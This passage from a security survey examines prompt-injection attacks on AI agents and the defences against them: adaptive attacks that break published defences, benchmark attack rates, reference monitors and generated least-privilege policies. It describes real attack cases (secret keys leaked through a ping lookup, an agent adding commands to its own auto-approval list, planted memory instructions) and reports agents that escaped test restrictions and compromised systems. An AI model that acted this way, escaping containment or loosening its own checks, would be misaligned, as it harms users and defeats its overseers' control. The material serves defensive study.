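Developers have mostly tested such defences against fixed lists of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who knew the defence and could adjust to it. Ten address prompt injection, and two address jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to obtain harmful material.

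The automated attacks repeatedly proposed candidate texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and revised the most promising ones. One version used the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output. Another trained a second language model to write better candidates, and a third evolved them by repeated mutation and selection. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work.

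| Defence | Success rate of fixed attacks or as first reported | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| StruQ | near zero | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign (a later SecAlign model) | 2% | 96% |

The attacks on the fine-tuned models mostly imitated the developer's standing instructions, exploiting the same confusion of roles that weakens the instruction hierarchy. Filters that screen text before the model acts on it did little better. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90 per cent of the time and past PIGuard, the fourth, 71 per cent of the time.

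MELON, another of the twelve, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the tool results. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from the tool results, not the user, so MELON blocks it. The search succeeded against MELON in 76 per cent of cases with no information about the defence, and in 95 per cent with full information.

Nasr and colleagues draw a parallel with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed against new ones. The classifiers became meaningfully robust only when training included a continual search for new attacks, and only against the kind of attack searched for.

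These results show that attackers with ample resources can get through, but not how much they would need, because the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. The rates also come from different benchmarks and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Even an adaptive attack gives only a lower limit on what attackers can achieve. For instance, Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini beat PIGuard less than half as often as these attacks did. Taken alone, their results would have made PIGuard look like a fairly good filter.

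### Attack rates of current models

The companies that build the leading models now routinely train them to resist prompt injection and publish some of the results. In September 2026, Anthropic reported how Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of its current Fable 5.2, performed on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark consists of 1,804 attacks that people devised in public competitions and that worked on several models. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

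| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2 per cent at fifteen attempts, and most others fell between 24 and 53 per cent. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), direct attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely worked in OpenAI's tests, but attacks through tools and outside content worked more often. The second route matters more for an assistant that reads email.

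The Gray Swan benchmark is another fixed list of attacks. For coding tasks, Anthropic also used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from its failures. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 2.68 per cent of those on Opus 5 succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. This version succeeded in 90.93 per cent of its attempts on the same model and scenarios.

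Both versions of Shade had practised on the scenarios used in the test. Anthropic calls the conditions highly permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the target's exact set-up and risk detection with every attempt. The 90.93 per cent figure therefore doesn't estimate the risk to users, but it does show that the 2.68 per cent figure was a poor guide to how the next attacker would perform.

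The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87 per cent of attempts on Fable 5.1, but every compromised response came from Opus 4.8, an older model to which the service passes requests that look like cybersecurity risks. Fable 5.1 withstood the attack in all 2,826 requests it answered itself. That is impressive, but the service had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, and the rest may have been easier to withstand.

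Anthropic's products add probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. With the probes on, the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 fell from 90.93 to 18.21 per cent of attempts. It still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios, so the probes delayed an attacker with 200 attempts but did not stop it. Results were better in the browser, where the probes and a second check on tool calls together stopped every attack on Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios. However, those attacks were not adaptive, because red teamers had developed them against an earlier model.

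### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Real prompt injection attempts are not independent of one another, as older figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes these figures to a Gray Swan benchmark of several companies' models, while Narisetty and colleagues report them as results from coding tasks.

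| Attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The measured risk grows more slowly because some targets are harder than others. Repeated failures suggest that the target is hard, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed.

A simple model with two groups of targets reproduces the figures almost exactly. In the model, each attempt has a 7.46 per cent chance of success against 63 per cent of targets and no chance against the other 37 per cent. The average success rate for one attempt is 0.63 × 7.46, or 4.7 per cent. For ten attempts it is 0.63 × (1 − 0.9254¹⁰), or 34.0 per cent, and for a hundred it is 63.0 per cent. Other mixtures would fit three data points just as well, so this doesn't prove that any target would resist every attempt.

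If the two-group picture is roughly right, though, the slower growth does not protect a user in the vulnerable group. Her risk after a hundred attempts is above 99.9 per cent, and the average is lower only because other people's set-ups are safe from that attacker.

Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern when it operates a computer through the screen. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time with a single attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, success within 200 would have been practically certain. Safeguards lowered the figure for 200 attempts to 57.1 per cent.

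### Harm that only the meaning reveals

Training greatly lowers the success rates of injection attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned Gemini to follow the user's original request despite injections that an automated attacker kept generating. SecurityWeek reports that the success rate of one adaptive attack in an email scenario fell from 99.8 per cent on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6 per cent on Gemini 2.5. The Claude models' low rates on the Gray Swan benchmark are also due in large part to the models themselves, since Anthropic had switched off its injection-specific safeguards.

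A trained model can also catch attacks that a conventional rule would miss. Suppose the lookalike invoice contains an instruction to tell the plumber that his next visit is cancelled. A rule about tools and recipients would let the message through, because the user did ask for an email to the plumber, his address is in her contacts, and the assistant may use the email tool. A trained model can recognise that the user never asked to cancel anything, whatever wording or language the attacker used.

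Training on examples cannot certify a boundary between instructions and data, according to both the inseparability theorem and its critics. Training models against injection is still worthwhile because a model that resists most attacks leaves fewer for the other defences to stop.

### Accidents and attackers

Whether a low failure rate is acceptable depends on what causes the failures. If an assistant misreads one account number in a thousand, a household that pays fifty invoices a year would see about one mistake every twenty years and might reasonably accept that.

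An attacker can exploit even a success rate of one in a thousand, because sending another invoice after a failure costs almost nothing. Once an invoice works, the attacker receives the money and knows which wording to reuse. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is at most 10 per cent. This is true even if the attempts are correlated, because the chance of at least one success can never exceed the sum of the separate chances.

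The attacker also doesn't need to target a particular person's assistant. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, sending one email to each of 100,000 inboxes would succeed a hundred times on average. Many of those assistants may run the same model, so wording that works on one is likely to work on others.

Security engineers accept a small probability of a successful attack when the attacker can't improve the odds and has few attempts. A thief guessing a randomly chosen four-digit PIN has one chance in 10,000 per guess, however clever the thief is. If the cash machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses, the total risk is 3 in 10,000.

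A model's measured attack success rate is not fixed, since a better attacker can raise it from 2.68 to 90.93 per cent without any change to the model. An inbox also has no equivalent of the three-guess limit, because strangers can keep sending mail. The harness can at least reduce the damage, for example by asking the user to confirm any payment to a new account, even if the model classifies the invoice as genuine.

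## Reference monitors

Operating systems use a reference monitor to check every access to files and memory before it happens. A rule that users must confirm every payment to a new account needs the same complete coverage, because it protects them only if every payment passes through the code that applies the rule.

### Anderson's three conditions

Anderson separated the idea of a reference monitor from its implementation. The idea is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file, device or program that they might want to use. Each cell lists the permitted actions, such as "read" or "write". The implementation is the hardware and software that looks up every request in the table, and it has to meet three conditions:

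1. The system must always invoke it. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two conditions themselves.
2. It must be tamperproof, because a check that an attacker can alter is worthless.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, which Anderson equates with being able to prove it correct.

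He applied these conditions to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the supervisor, the counterpart of today's kernel, ran with this check switched off, even when working on a user's behalf. The check was therefore not always invoked. The supervisor itself also failed the conditions for a reference monitor. With its supporting software, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had broken into it several times, so it was not tamperproof.

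Penetration testing cannot replace verification. Anderson noted that every known team of testers had broken into its target, but that a failed attempt would only have left the target's security unknown. A low attack success rate likewise leaves a language model's security unknown.

### Policies that a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, a paper of 2000, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and stops the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done so far and of the step it is about to take. It has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done with different input. Any policy it enforces must therefore have three features:

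- One can judge each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- A run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property. It forbids some definite event, so a violation always shows at a definite step.

Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "nothing read", where it allows every step, and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. It then allows everything except sending.

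Access control is a safety property because the forbidden access is itself the violation. "The plumber eventually gets his money" is not a safety property, because the assistant could still pay him after any delay, so a monitor could never declare a violation. A monitor that can block bad payments also can't make the assistant send a good one. Adding a deadline would make the violation definite, but the monitor still couldn't enforce the deadline, because it would pass even if the monitor stopped the program. The three features are therefore necessary but not always sufficient.

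Rules about information flow fail for a different reason. Suppose the assistant reads a private email and then writes "done" to the plumber. That word reveals something about the email only if the assistant would have written something else had the email been different. A monitor that watches a single run cannot determine this. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, but that rule would also stop the assistant from replying to the plumber after reading his invoice.

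Schneider also showed that monitors combine easily. If several run side by side, the program can take only the steps they all allow, so adding a monitor that can only block steps never weakens the others.

### A payment rule at the tool boundary

The idea carries over well to the point where the model hands a tool call to the harness. Schneider's analysis makes no assumption about how the program chooses its steps, so the program may as well be a language model. Ordinary code can check a tool call as a kernel checks a system call. The rule about new accounts is a safety property, and the monitor only has to store a set A of approved accounts:

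```
at the start:                  A = accounts the user has paid before
user confirms account a:       add a to A
model requests pay(a, amount): allow if a is in A, otherwise refuse
```

The harness has to get the confirmation directly from the user, for example through a button, because a sentence in the context window saying that she agreed could come from an attacker. The rule then holds whatever the model reads or outputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore doesn't count a forbidden action as a security violation if the monitor blocks it before execution.

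The paper gives three reasons for preferring explicit rules. People can explain each decision by pointing to a rule, and they can analyse the rules themselves instead of only testing them against known attacks. Third, as long as enforcement stays correct, narrowing the set of permitted actions never allows something that was forbidden before. Further training has no such guarantee, because it can change how the model responds to any input.

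### Many routes to one effect

Checking every payment is simple if the agent can move money only through a single payment tool. Many agents have broader tools, such as a shell that can run any command on the computer. Pirch and colleagues point out that an agent may read a file with cat, grep, sed or other programs, and a rule attached to one of them does not cover the rest. A malicious skill can also replace a trusted tool with its own version, so that the harness approves one program and the computer runs another. Pirch and colleagues recommend that the harness keep a fixed list of tools, record where each came from and route sensitive operations through narrow interfaces.

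A sandbox can control only the effects that pass through it. The agent IronClaw, for example, limits which files and web addresses a tool can reach, but only when it calls the tool directly rather than through a separate tool server. If an agent is barred from the internet but can use a service that has internet access, the monitor must also check the agent's requests to that service.

Long before there were agents, Schneider warned that a ban on sending messages works only if the definition of "send" includes every way to send one, even those "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

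Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had such a gap in 2025. It asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running ping, which tests whether another computer responds. To find a computer by name, ping first triggers a lookup of that name over the network. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which instructions hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and leak them through such a lookup. In Anderson's terms, exempting ping from approval made it part of the security apparatus, so someone should have verified everything it does on the network.

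### Memory and settings that an attacker can change

A monitor is tamperproof only if untrusted programs can change neither its code nor its policy. Amp, a programming agent from Sourcegraph, kept its list of automatically approved commands in a settings file that the agent itself could edit. An injected instruction could make the agent add a command to the list and then run it, so an attacker could change the policy even though the check still worked. The remedy is to make the file read-only for the agent and require a person's approval for any change.

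Long-term memory is a less clear case. In 2024, a malicious document or website could plant instructions in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. These instructions persisted into later conversations and made the app send what the user wrote to the attacker's server by putting it in the address of an invisible image. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies this as tampering with the trusted computing base, on the grounds that the memory should be a trusted record of the user's preferences.

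That classification depends on what relies on the memory. If only the model reads it, the memory is another untrusted input, and a monitor outside the model remains intact, although the attacker can influence every later session. If the harness acts on a note in the memory that the user has approved an account, the attacker can change the policy itself. The set A in the payment rule therefore has to be stored where neither the model nor its tools can write.

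### Models as monitors

Writing rules for every tool and situation takes a lot of work, so some developers ask a second model to judge each action. This violates the requirement that people be able to verify the monitor. A language model's size makes verification hard, but the greater difficulty is that it has no specification to prove it correct against. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that no formal statement defines which actions the model should allow or deny after a given history.

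Nobody can calculate a limit on the chance that a model will fail when it reads text written by an attacker. This is a bigger obstacle than randomness itself. Cryptographic checks can also fail by chance, but cryptographers can calculate a limit on that chance, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Adding a second model as a guard doesn't remove the problem, since researchers have designed attacks that get past both models together.

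A second model can still be useful if it can only refuse. Because monitors combine in the way Schneider described, a model that vetoes some of the calls that fixed rules permit cannot weaken those rules. It might catch harmful messages that the rules let through, and its mistakes would only block some legitimate actions. If the model can also approve calls that the rules forbid, it becomes part of the trusted computing base, and the rules no longer guarantee anything.

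Ordinary code can also be a poor monitor. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw's security audit looks for "eval", a function that runs text as code, but recognises it only when its parentheses are on the same line, so it misses other valid ways of writing the same thing. Code still has the advantage that people can find such a flaw by reading it and then check that they have fixed it.

### The semantic gap

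People usually state a policy in terms of meaning, while the system enforces it on events such as clicks or file accesses. Security researchers call the distance between the two the semantic gap. Rules at different levels run into different difficulties:

| Level | Example of a rule | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | "Do not click at this position" | The position does not show what the button does |
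| Messages to a website | "Only add comments to issue 745" | Someone has to know what each site's messages mean |
| Ordinary language | "Do not share sensitive data" | "Sensitive" has no formal definition |

Many browser agents work through clicks and keystrokes. A click that posts a comment and one that deletes it may differ only in their position on the screen, which changes with the layout. A rule about sensitive data, by contrast, is too vague for code to check. A developer can ban something more definite, such as messages that contain card numbers, but this covers only part of what people mean by "sensitive".

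In 2025, Meng, Feng and colleagues designed ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that works at a level in between. However an agent operates a page, its actions reach the website as HTTP messages, the web's standard requests and replies. These messages capture the actions in a meaningful form, as Christodorescu and colleagues explain, so ceLLMate defines and enforces its policies at this level. If a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 of a software project, a policy can permit a new comment on that issue and refuse all other changes. Checking every access is also easier at this level, because a button and a keyboard shortcut that do the same thing can both lead to the same message.

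The approach relies on the website's developers to explain what the messages mean. Someone also has to turn the user's sentence into a policy, which is a separate problem.

### Eleven attacks and five principles

The Claude Code, Amp and ChatGPT cases belong to a set of eleven real attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues analysed. For each attack, they identified which of five security principles the system had violated. Complete mediation is another name for Anderson's condition that the monitor checks every access, and the "human weak link" principle requires designers to allow for people's mistakes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* presents the analysis again, but its summary table and its descriptions of the cases give different totals:

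| Principle violated | Attacks in the summary table | Attacks in the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | 2 | 3 |
| Human weak link | 2 | 1 |

The table and the descriptions differ on three attacks. The description of the ChatGPT memory attack adds least privilege, because the app could contact any server at any time. The description of an attack on the code editor Cursor adds complete mediation and tamper resistance. The description of an attack on ChatGPT Operator, a browser agent, omits the human weak link, which the table includes.

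These differences do not change the overall picture, but the classification depends heavily on judgement. The ping attack, for example, counts under least privilege and information flow, although one could equally call it a gap in mediation. The sample is also narrow, since ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who co-authored the original analysis. Most of them steal data, so it is unsurprising that information flow appears in every row. The counts show which principles can explain known attacks, but not how common each weakness is among agents.

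### Tests of OpenClaw-style agents

Two studies in 2026 tested the protections of agents like OpenClaw, which run on the user's computer with access to files, a shell and online accounts. Users can extend these agents with skills from public marketplaces.

Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four such agents, mostly with the recommended default settings. Eleven of the attacks came from someone who could send the agent messages, and five came from a malicious skill. The researchers ran each agent in a virtual machine and used kernel-level monitoring to detect whether an attack had taken effect. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

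| Agent | Succeeded | Failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Sandboxes made a clear difference where they applied. Five attacks targeted things a sandbox should protect, such as the agent's code, settings and stored credentials. All five worked on OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, but only one worked on IronClaw, one on NemoClaw and none on Nanobot. On all four agents, however, an attacker could read another user's secrets and get the agent to message outsiders. None had a boundary between users or a check on whom the agent could contact.

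These results come from an open-weight Qwen model. When Pirch and colleagues switched to GPT-5.5, six of the seven attacks still worked on IronClaw, but only five of the 16 worked on OpenClaw. They conclude that the choice of model hardly matters for a substantial part of the attacks. The OpenClaw result suggests that it matters quite a lot when the harness offers little protection. However, they did not adapt the attacks to the new model, as a determined attacker would.

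In the larger study, *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran 406 attack tasks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, a variant of OpenClaw with added defences. For many tasks, they planted fake credentials in the agent's workspace, then used ordinary code to search for them in nine output channels, including replies, outgoing messages and logs. For others, the code checked whether a planted instruction had changed what the agent did. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

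| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |

All five models now have successors, so the table is a better guide to the platforms than to current models. Malicious plugins are the clearest example of an attack that bypasses the monitor. The harness loads a plugin as part of its own program, so the plugin's code does not pass through the model or the tool boundary. These attacks always succeeded on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model the agent used. They never succeeded on SeClaw, which does not load plugins that come with skills, so its users lose that feature.

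Closing one channel sometimes moved a leak to another. On OpenClaw, the agent wrote notifications as free text, and some models left out credentials without being told to. SeClaw replaced the free text with a structured tool call with a message field, and credentials then appeared in that field. Niu and colleagues use this to explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on SeClaw in some respects, including prompt injection, where its rate rose from 58.0 to 71.0 per cent. A structured call is easier for a monitor to inspect, but the monitor can only stop the leak if it has a rule about what the field may contain.

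Other defences had little effect on the attacks they were meant to stop. A guard model that screened incoming text lowered the attack success rate by about 6 percentage points compared with OpenClaw, and a memory audit with snapshots lowered it by about 1 point.

### The objection that capable models will escape

Some critics argue that a sufficiently capable model will get past any monitor or sandbox. In 2026, OpenAI described an incident in which its agents escaped the restrictions of internal tests and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that mediation was incomplete because the protections did not check every path across the boundary. The incident therefore does not show that containment is impossible. The paper concedes that complete mediation is difficult to build and validate, especially when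 it depends on large, general-purpose services.

The reply is sound but easy to make after an escape, since almost any escape involves a path that nobody checked. It would be more convincing if developers could show in advance that no such path exists, as Anderson's verifiability condition requires. He designed the reference monitor to withstand hostile users who could write and run their own programs, so the concept already accounts for a skilful adversary inside the system. A more capable model does make verification more urgent, because it may find gaps that human testers have missed.

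A verified monitor protects only against what its policy forbids, so it can work correctly and still allow a harmful action that a model's output persuaded a user to approve. Anderson also left several matters outside the concept, including physical security and the reliable identification of users.

### A well-formed payment to the wrong account

In the plumber's case, suppose the monitor meets all three of Anderson's conditions, but the model has taken the account number from the attacker's invoice. The monitor receives a call to the payment tool with a valid account number and a plausible amount. A call based on the real invoice would differ only in the account number, and nothing in the call shows which account the user meant.

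If she has paid the plumber before, the set A contains his account number, and the monitor blocks payment to the attacker's. If this is his first invoice, A contains neither account, and the monitor prompts her to confirm whichever one the model chose. She cannot recognise the number, because her contacts contain no bank details. She could phone the plumber for his account number, and the monitor could then allow payment only to that account.

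## Least privilege when the task is stated in ordinary language

A reference monitor can refuse only what its policy forbids, so someone has to decide what the policy should permit. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and user should have only the permissions needed to complete the job. Zhang and colleagues add that a program should give up any extra rights as soon as the action that required them is complete.

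The principle limits the damage from mistakes as well as from attacks. A program that makes nightly backups needs to read every file but doesn't need to send email. If it lacks permission to send email, an attacker who takes it over cannot use it to mail the files out.

### What the principle presupposes

An administrator can work out which permissions a backup program needs because its job is the same every night. Its code is also fixed, so a reviewer can check which files and services it uses. And the administrator knows enough about permissions to write the policy correctly.

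A phone app meets these conditions fairly well, because its developer knows in advance what it is for. On Android, the developer selects permissions from the operating system's list, and Christodorescu and colleagues point out that people can also analyse the app's code to see why it needs each one. If a torch app requested the user's contacts, a reviewer could see that its stated function doesn't need them.

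An agent meets none of these conditions. The user sets its task at the time of the request, and there is no fixed program to analyse, because the model in effect writes a new one for each request. The user knows the task best but usually cannot write a security policy.

Whoever writes the policy also has to know what each tool does, but a tool's description may be incomplete. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool whose description mentions only writing a file, but whose code also reports the size of each file to a metrics service. A policy that permits the tool for writing files also permits these reports.

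### Two requests about issue 745

Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two requests to a browser agent. The user first types "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", where GitLab is a website for managing software projects. For this, the agent needs access only to that issue and its comment box. The user then types "summarize issue 745 for me".

| Event | Permissions needed | Change |
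|---|---|---|
| User requests a comment | Open issue 745, add a comment | |
| User requests a summary | Open issue 745 | The right to comment should end |
| Agent reads that issue 745 depends on another issue | Open both issues | Untrusted text is the reason for a new permission |

When the second request arrives, the context window already contains the issue page, including other people's comments. If the agent still had permission to comment, an instruction hidden on that page could make the agent post under the user's name.

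The harness could clear the context and derive a new policy from the second request. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this secure, but with the drawback that the agent loses everything it has learned so far. The harness could instead keep the context and derive the policy only from the user's sentences. That works here because both sentences contain the number 745. It would fail for "now summarise the one it depends on", because only the untrusted page identifies that issue.

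### Rules written by hand

The oldest way to obtain a policy is for an expert to write one in advance for all tasks. *Contextual Agent Security*, a 2025 paper by Tsai and Bagdasarian, tested two such policies on an agent with 20 file and email tasks. The first blocked every action that changed anything, and the agent completed no tasks. The second allowed everything except deletion, and the agent completed 12.2 on average. However, the second policy did not stop the agent from following instructions in an inbox message to forward emails, even when the user's task did not call for forwarding.

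A fixed policy works poorly because the same action can be right in one task and wrong in another. Adam and colleagues describe a user who has an agent copy a configuration file into a new project and later publish the project publicly on GitHub. The file contains a secret key, so the two steps together leak it. They observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku. A general rule could prevent the leak only by banning something broad, such as all network access, and users would soon turn that rule off.

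### Conseca's policies from trusted context

Tsai and Bagdasarian's own system, Conseca, has a language model write a new policy for each request:

1. The policy model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and some trusted context. In the prototype, the trusted context included email addresses, file names and the date, but not the contents of emails or files.
2. For each tool, the model outputs whether the agent may use it, which arguments it may use and a reason in plain English.
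3. Ordinary code checks every action against this policy. If it refuses one, it returns the reason to the agent, which can try something else.

The policy model never reads a stranger's email, so the email cannot influence the policy. For the request "Get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent", the model wrote a policy that allowed replies to work addresses with "urgent" in the subject line and forbade deleting anything.

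With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks on average, compared with 14.0 with no policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email with an instruction to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent obeyed even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. These are preliminary results from one planted email and tasks the researchers made up.

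The exception reflects a limit of the design. If a user writes "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", the policy model cannot predict which permissions the agent will need, because the policy model is not allowed to read the email. The policy must then be either too narrow for the job or broad enough for an attacker to exploit.

### Progent's rules and updates

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change while the agent works. A Progent policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments, such as "allow a Slack message when the recipient is alice". Ordinary code blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request alone, then proposes updates as the agent learns more.

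The updates are risky because the model reads untrusted tool results when it writes them. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the change from P to P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent automatically applies a change that narrows the policy, meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one forbade. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Depending on the configuration, a person approves or rejects the expansion, or the software does so automatically.

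An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, compares the policies by searching for a tool call that the new one allows and the old one forbids. Suppose the old policy allows payments of up to £400 to any account. If the new one allows up to £400 to a single account, no such call exists, so the change is a narrowing. If the new one allows up to £600, a payment of £500 is such a call, so the change is an expansion.

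In Shi and colleagues' example, the user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack, so the policy must be expanded to include tools for reading emails and posting messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy is narrowed to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the policy model responds by proposing to allow this, the change would be another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

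Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls never grows without approval. This solves part of the GitLab problem. Going from commenting to summarising narrows the set, so it is safe to apply even with untrusted text in the context. Opening the other issue expands it, and the solver cannot determine whether that serves the user or an attacker.

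### Progent's results on AgentDojo

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent while largely preserving the agent's ability to finish its tasks. Without updates to the initial policy, the rate was 2.5 per cent. This suggests that the user's request often contains enough information to rule out the attacker's goal.

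For the 1.0 per cent result, the researchers approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. Monotonic confinement therefore contributed nothing to this figure, which measures how well GPT-4o wrote and revised the rules. When a careful person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, the rate fell to zero. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few expansions to check.

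The researchers also left out two attacks that misled the agent into booking the wrong hotel. They reasoned that an attacker who controls the source of information can falsify it, and that even a person could not detect the falsehood. That is a fair limit on Progent's scope, but it means the 1.0 per cent figure does not cover attacks like the false account number on the plumber's invoice.

*Progent* tests three adaptive attacks, again with automatic approval. One adds a request to update the policy so that it permits the attacker's tools, and another automatically searches for effective wording. The attack success rate rose only slightly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) nevertheless identifies the update step as a weakness, because it depends on a language model to filter malicious instructions out of tool results. If approval is automatic,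 or the user approves everything, only this filtering can prevent an expansion of permissions.

### A reproduction with a smaller model

In 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both agent and policy model. They wrote one adaptive attack, a template meant to make the policy model permit the malicious action by presenting it as a harmless step the user had already authorised. The table shows attack success rates averaged over three runs.

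| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent greatly reduced the standard attack's success here too, but the drawbacks were greater than in the original study. The share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to the language model.

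The adaptive result is very weak evidence about determined attackers. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, so it was probably a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite disguise made the agent itself less likely to obey. They also used a single handwritten template, whereas Nasr and colleagues broke the twelve defences in their study by trying and revising many candidates.

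The weak model is another reason for caution. In the workspace environment, it did not follow the injected instructions even with no defence, so that environment, which makes up a third of the average, could not show any effect of Progent. The researchers used only eight user tasks per environment and did not try an attack that stays within the permitted tools. The three runs show that the figures are repeatable, but they do not show whether a better attack would fail.

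### Agreement between a sentence and a policy

A low attack success rate does not show that a policy matches the user's request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a stricter test, mutual entailment. In every state the system can reach, the formal policy must allow exactly the actions that the request permits.

Conseca's published policy for urgent work emails contains a rule that is looser than the reason attached to it. According to that reason, the recipient must be one of the work users, but the rule only checks whether the address contains "@work.com". It would also accept "eve@work.com.evil.net", which belongs to a different domain, so the monitor could enforce the rule perfectly and still let the email through.

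A careful reader can find that mistake because the intended meaning is clear. The meaning of "urgent" is less clear. The policy requires the word in the subject line, so the agent could not reply to an email headed "Server down". The user's sentence also leaves open whether they wanted a reply to an advertisement headed "Urgent offer".

Software cannot mechanically check whether a formal policy agrees with a task stated in ordinary language. It would have to derive a definite yes or no from the task description for every possible tool call, then compare each with the policy's answer. But a complete list of such answers would already be a formal policy. A language model can estimate what the description implies, but then the check is probabilistic.

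*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists three open problems. The first is to define what words such as "sensitive" refer to in a given system. The second is to find out whether restricting the form of requests and policies would make the check reliable enough to be useful. The third is to establish a limit on how far a translator's policy can diverge from the original sentence.

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) restricts the model to filling in a small template, from which a compiler with fixed rules builds the policy. Translating the policy back into ordinary language then helps to verify it. This could expose a condition that the model dropped, but it helps less with ambiguity, because a vague word can pass through both translations unchanged.

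### How accurate generated policies are

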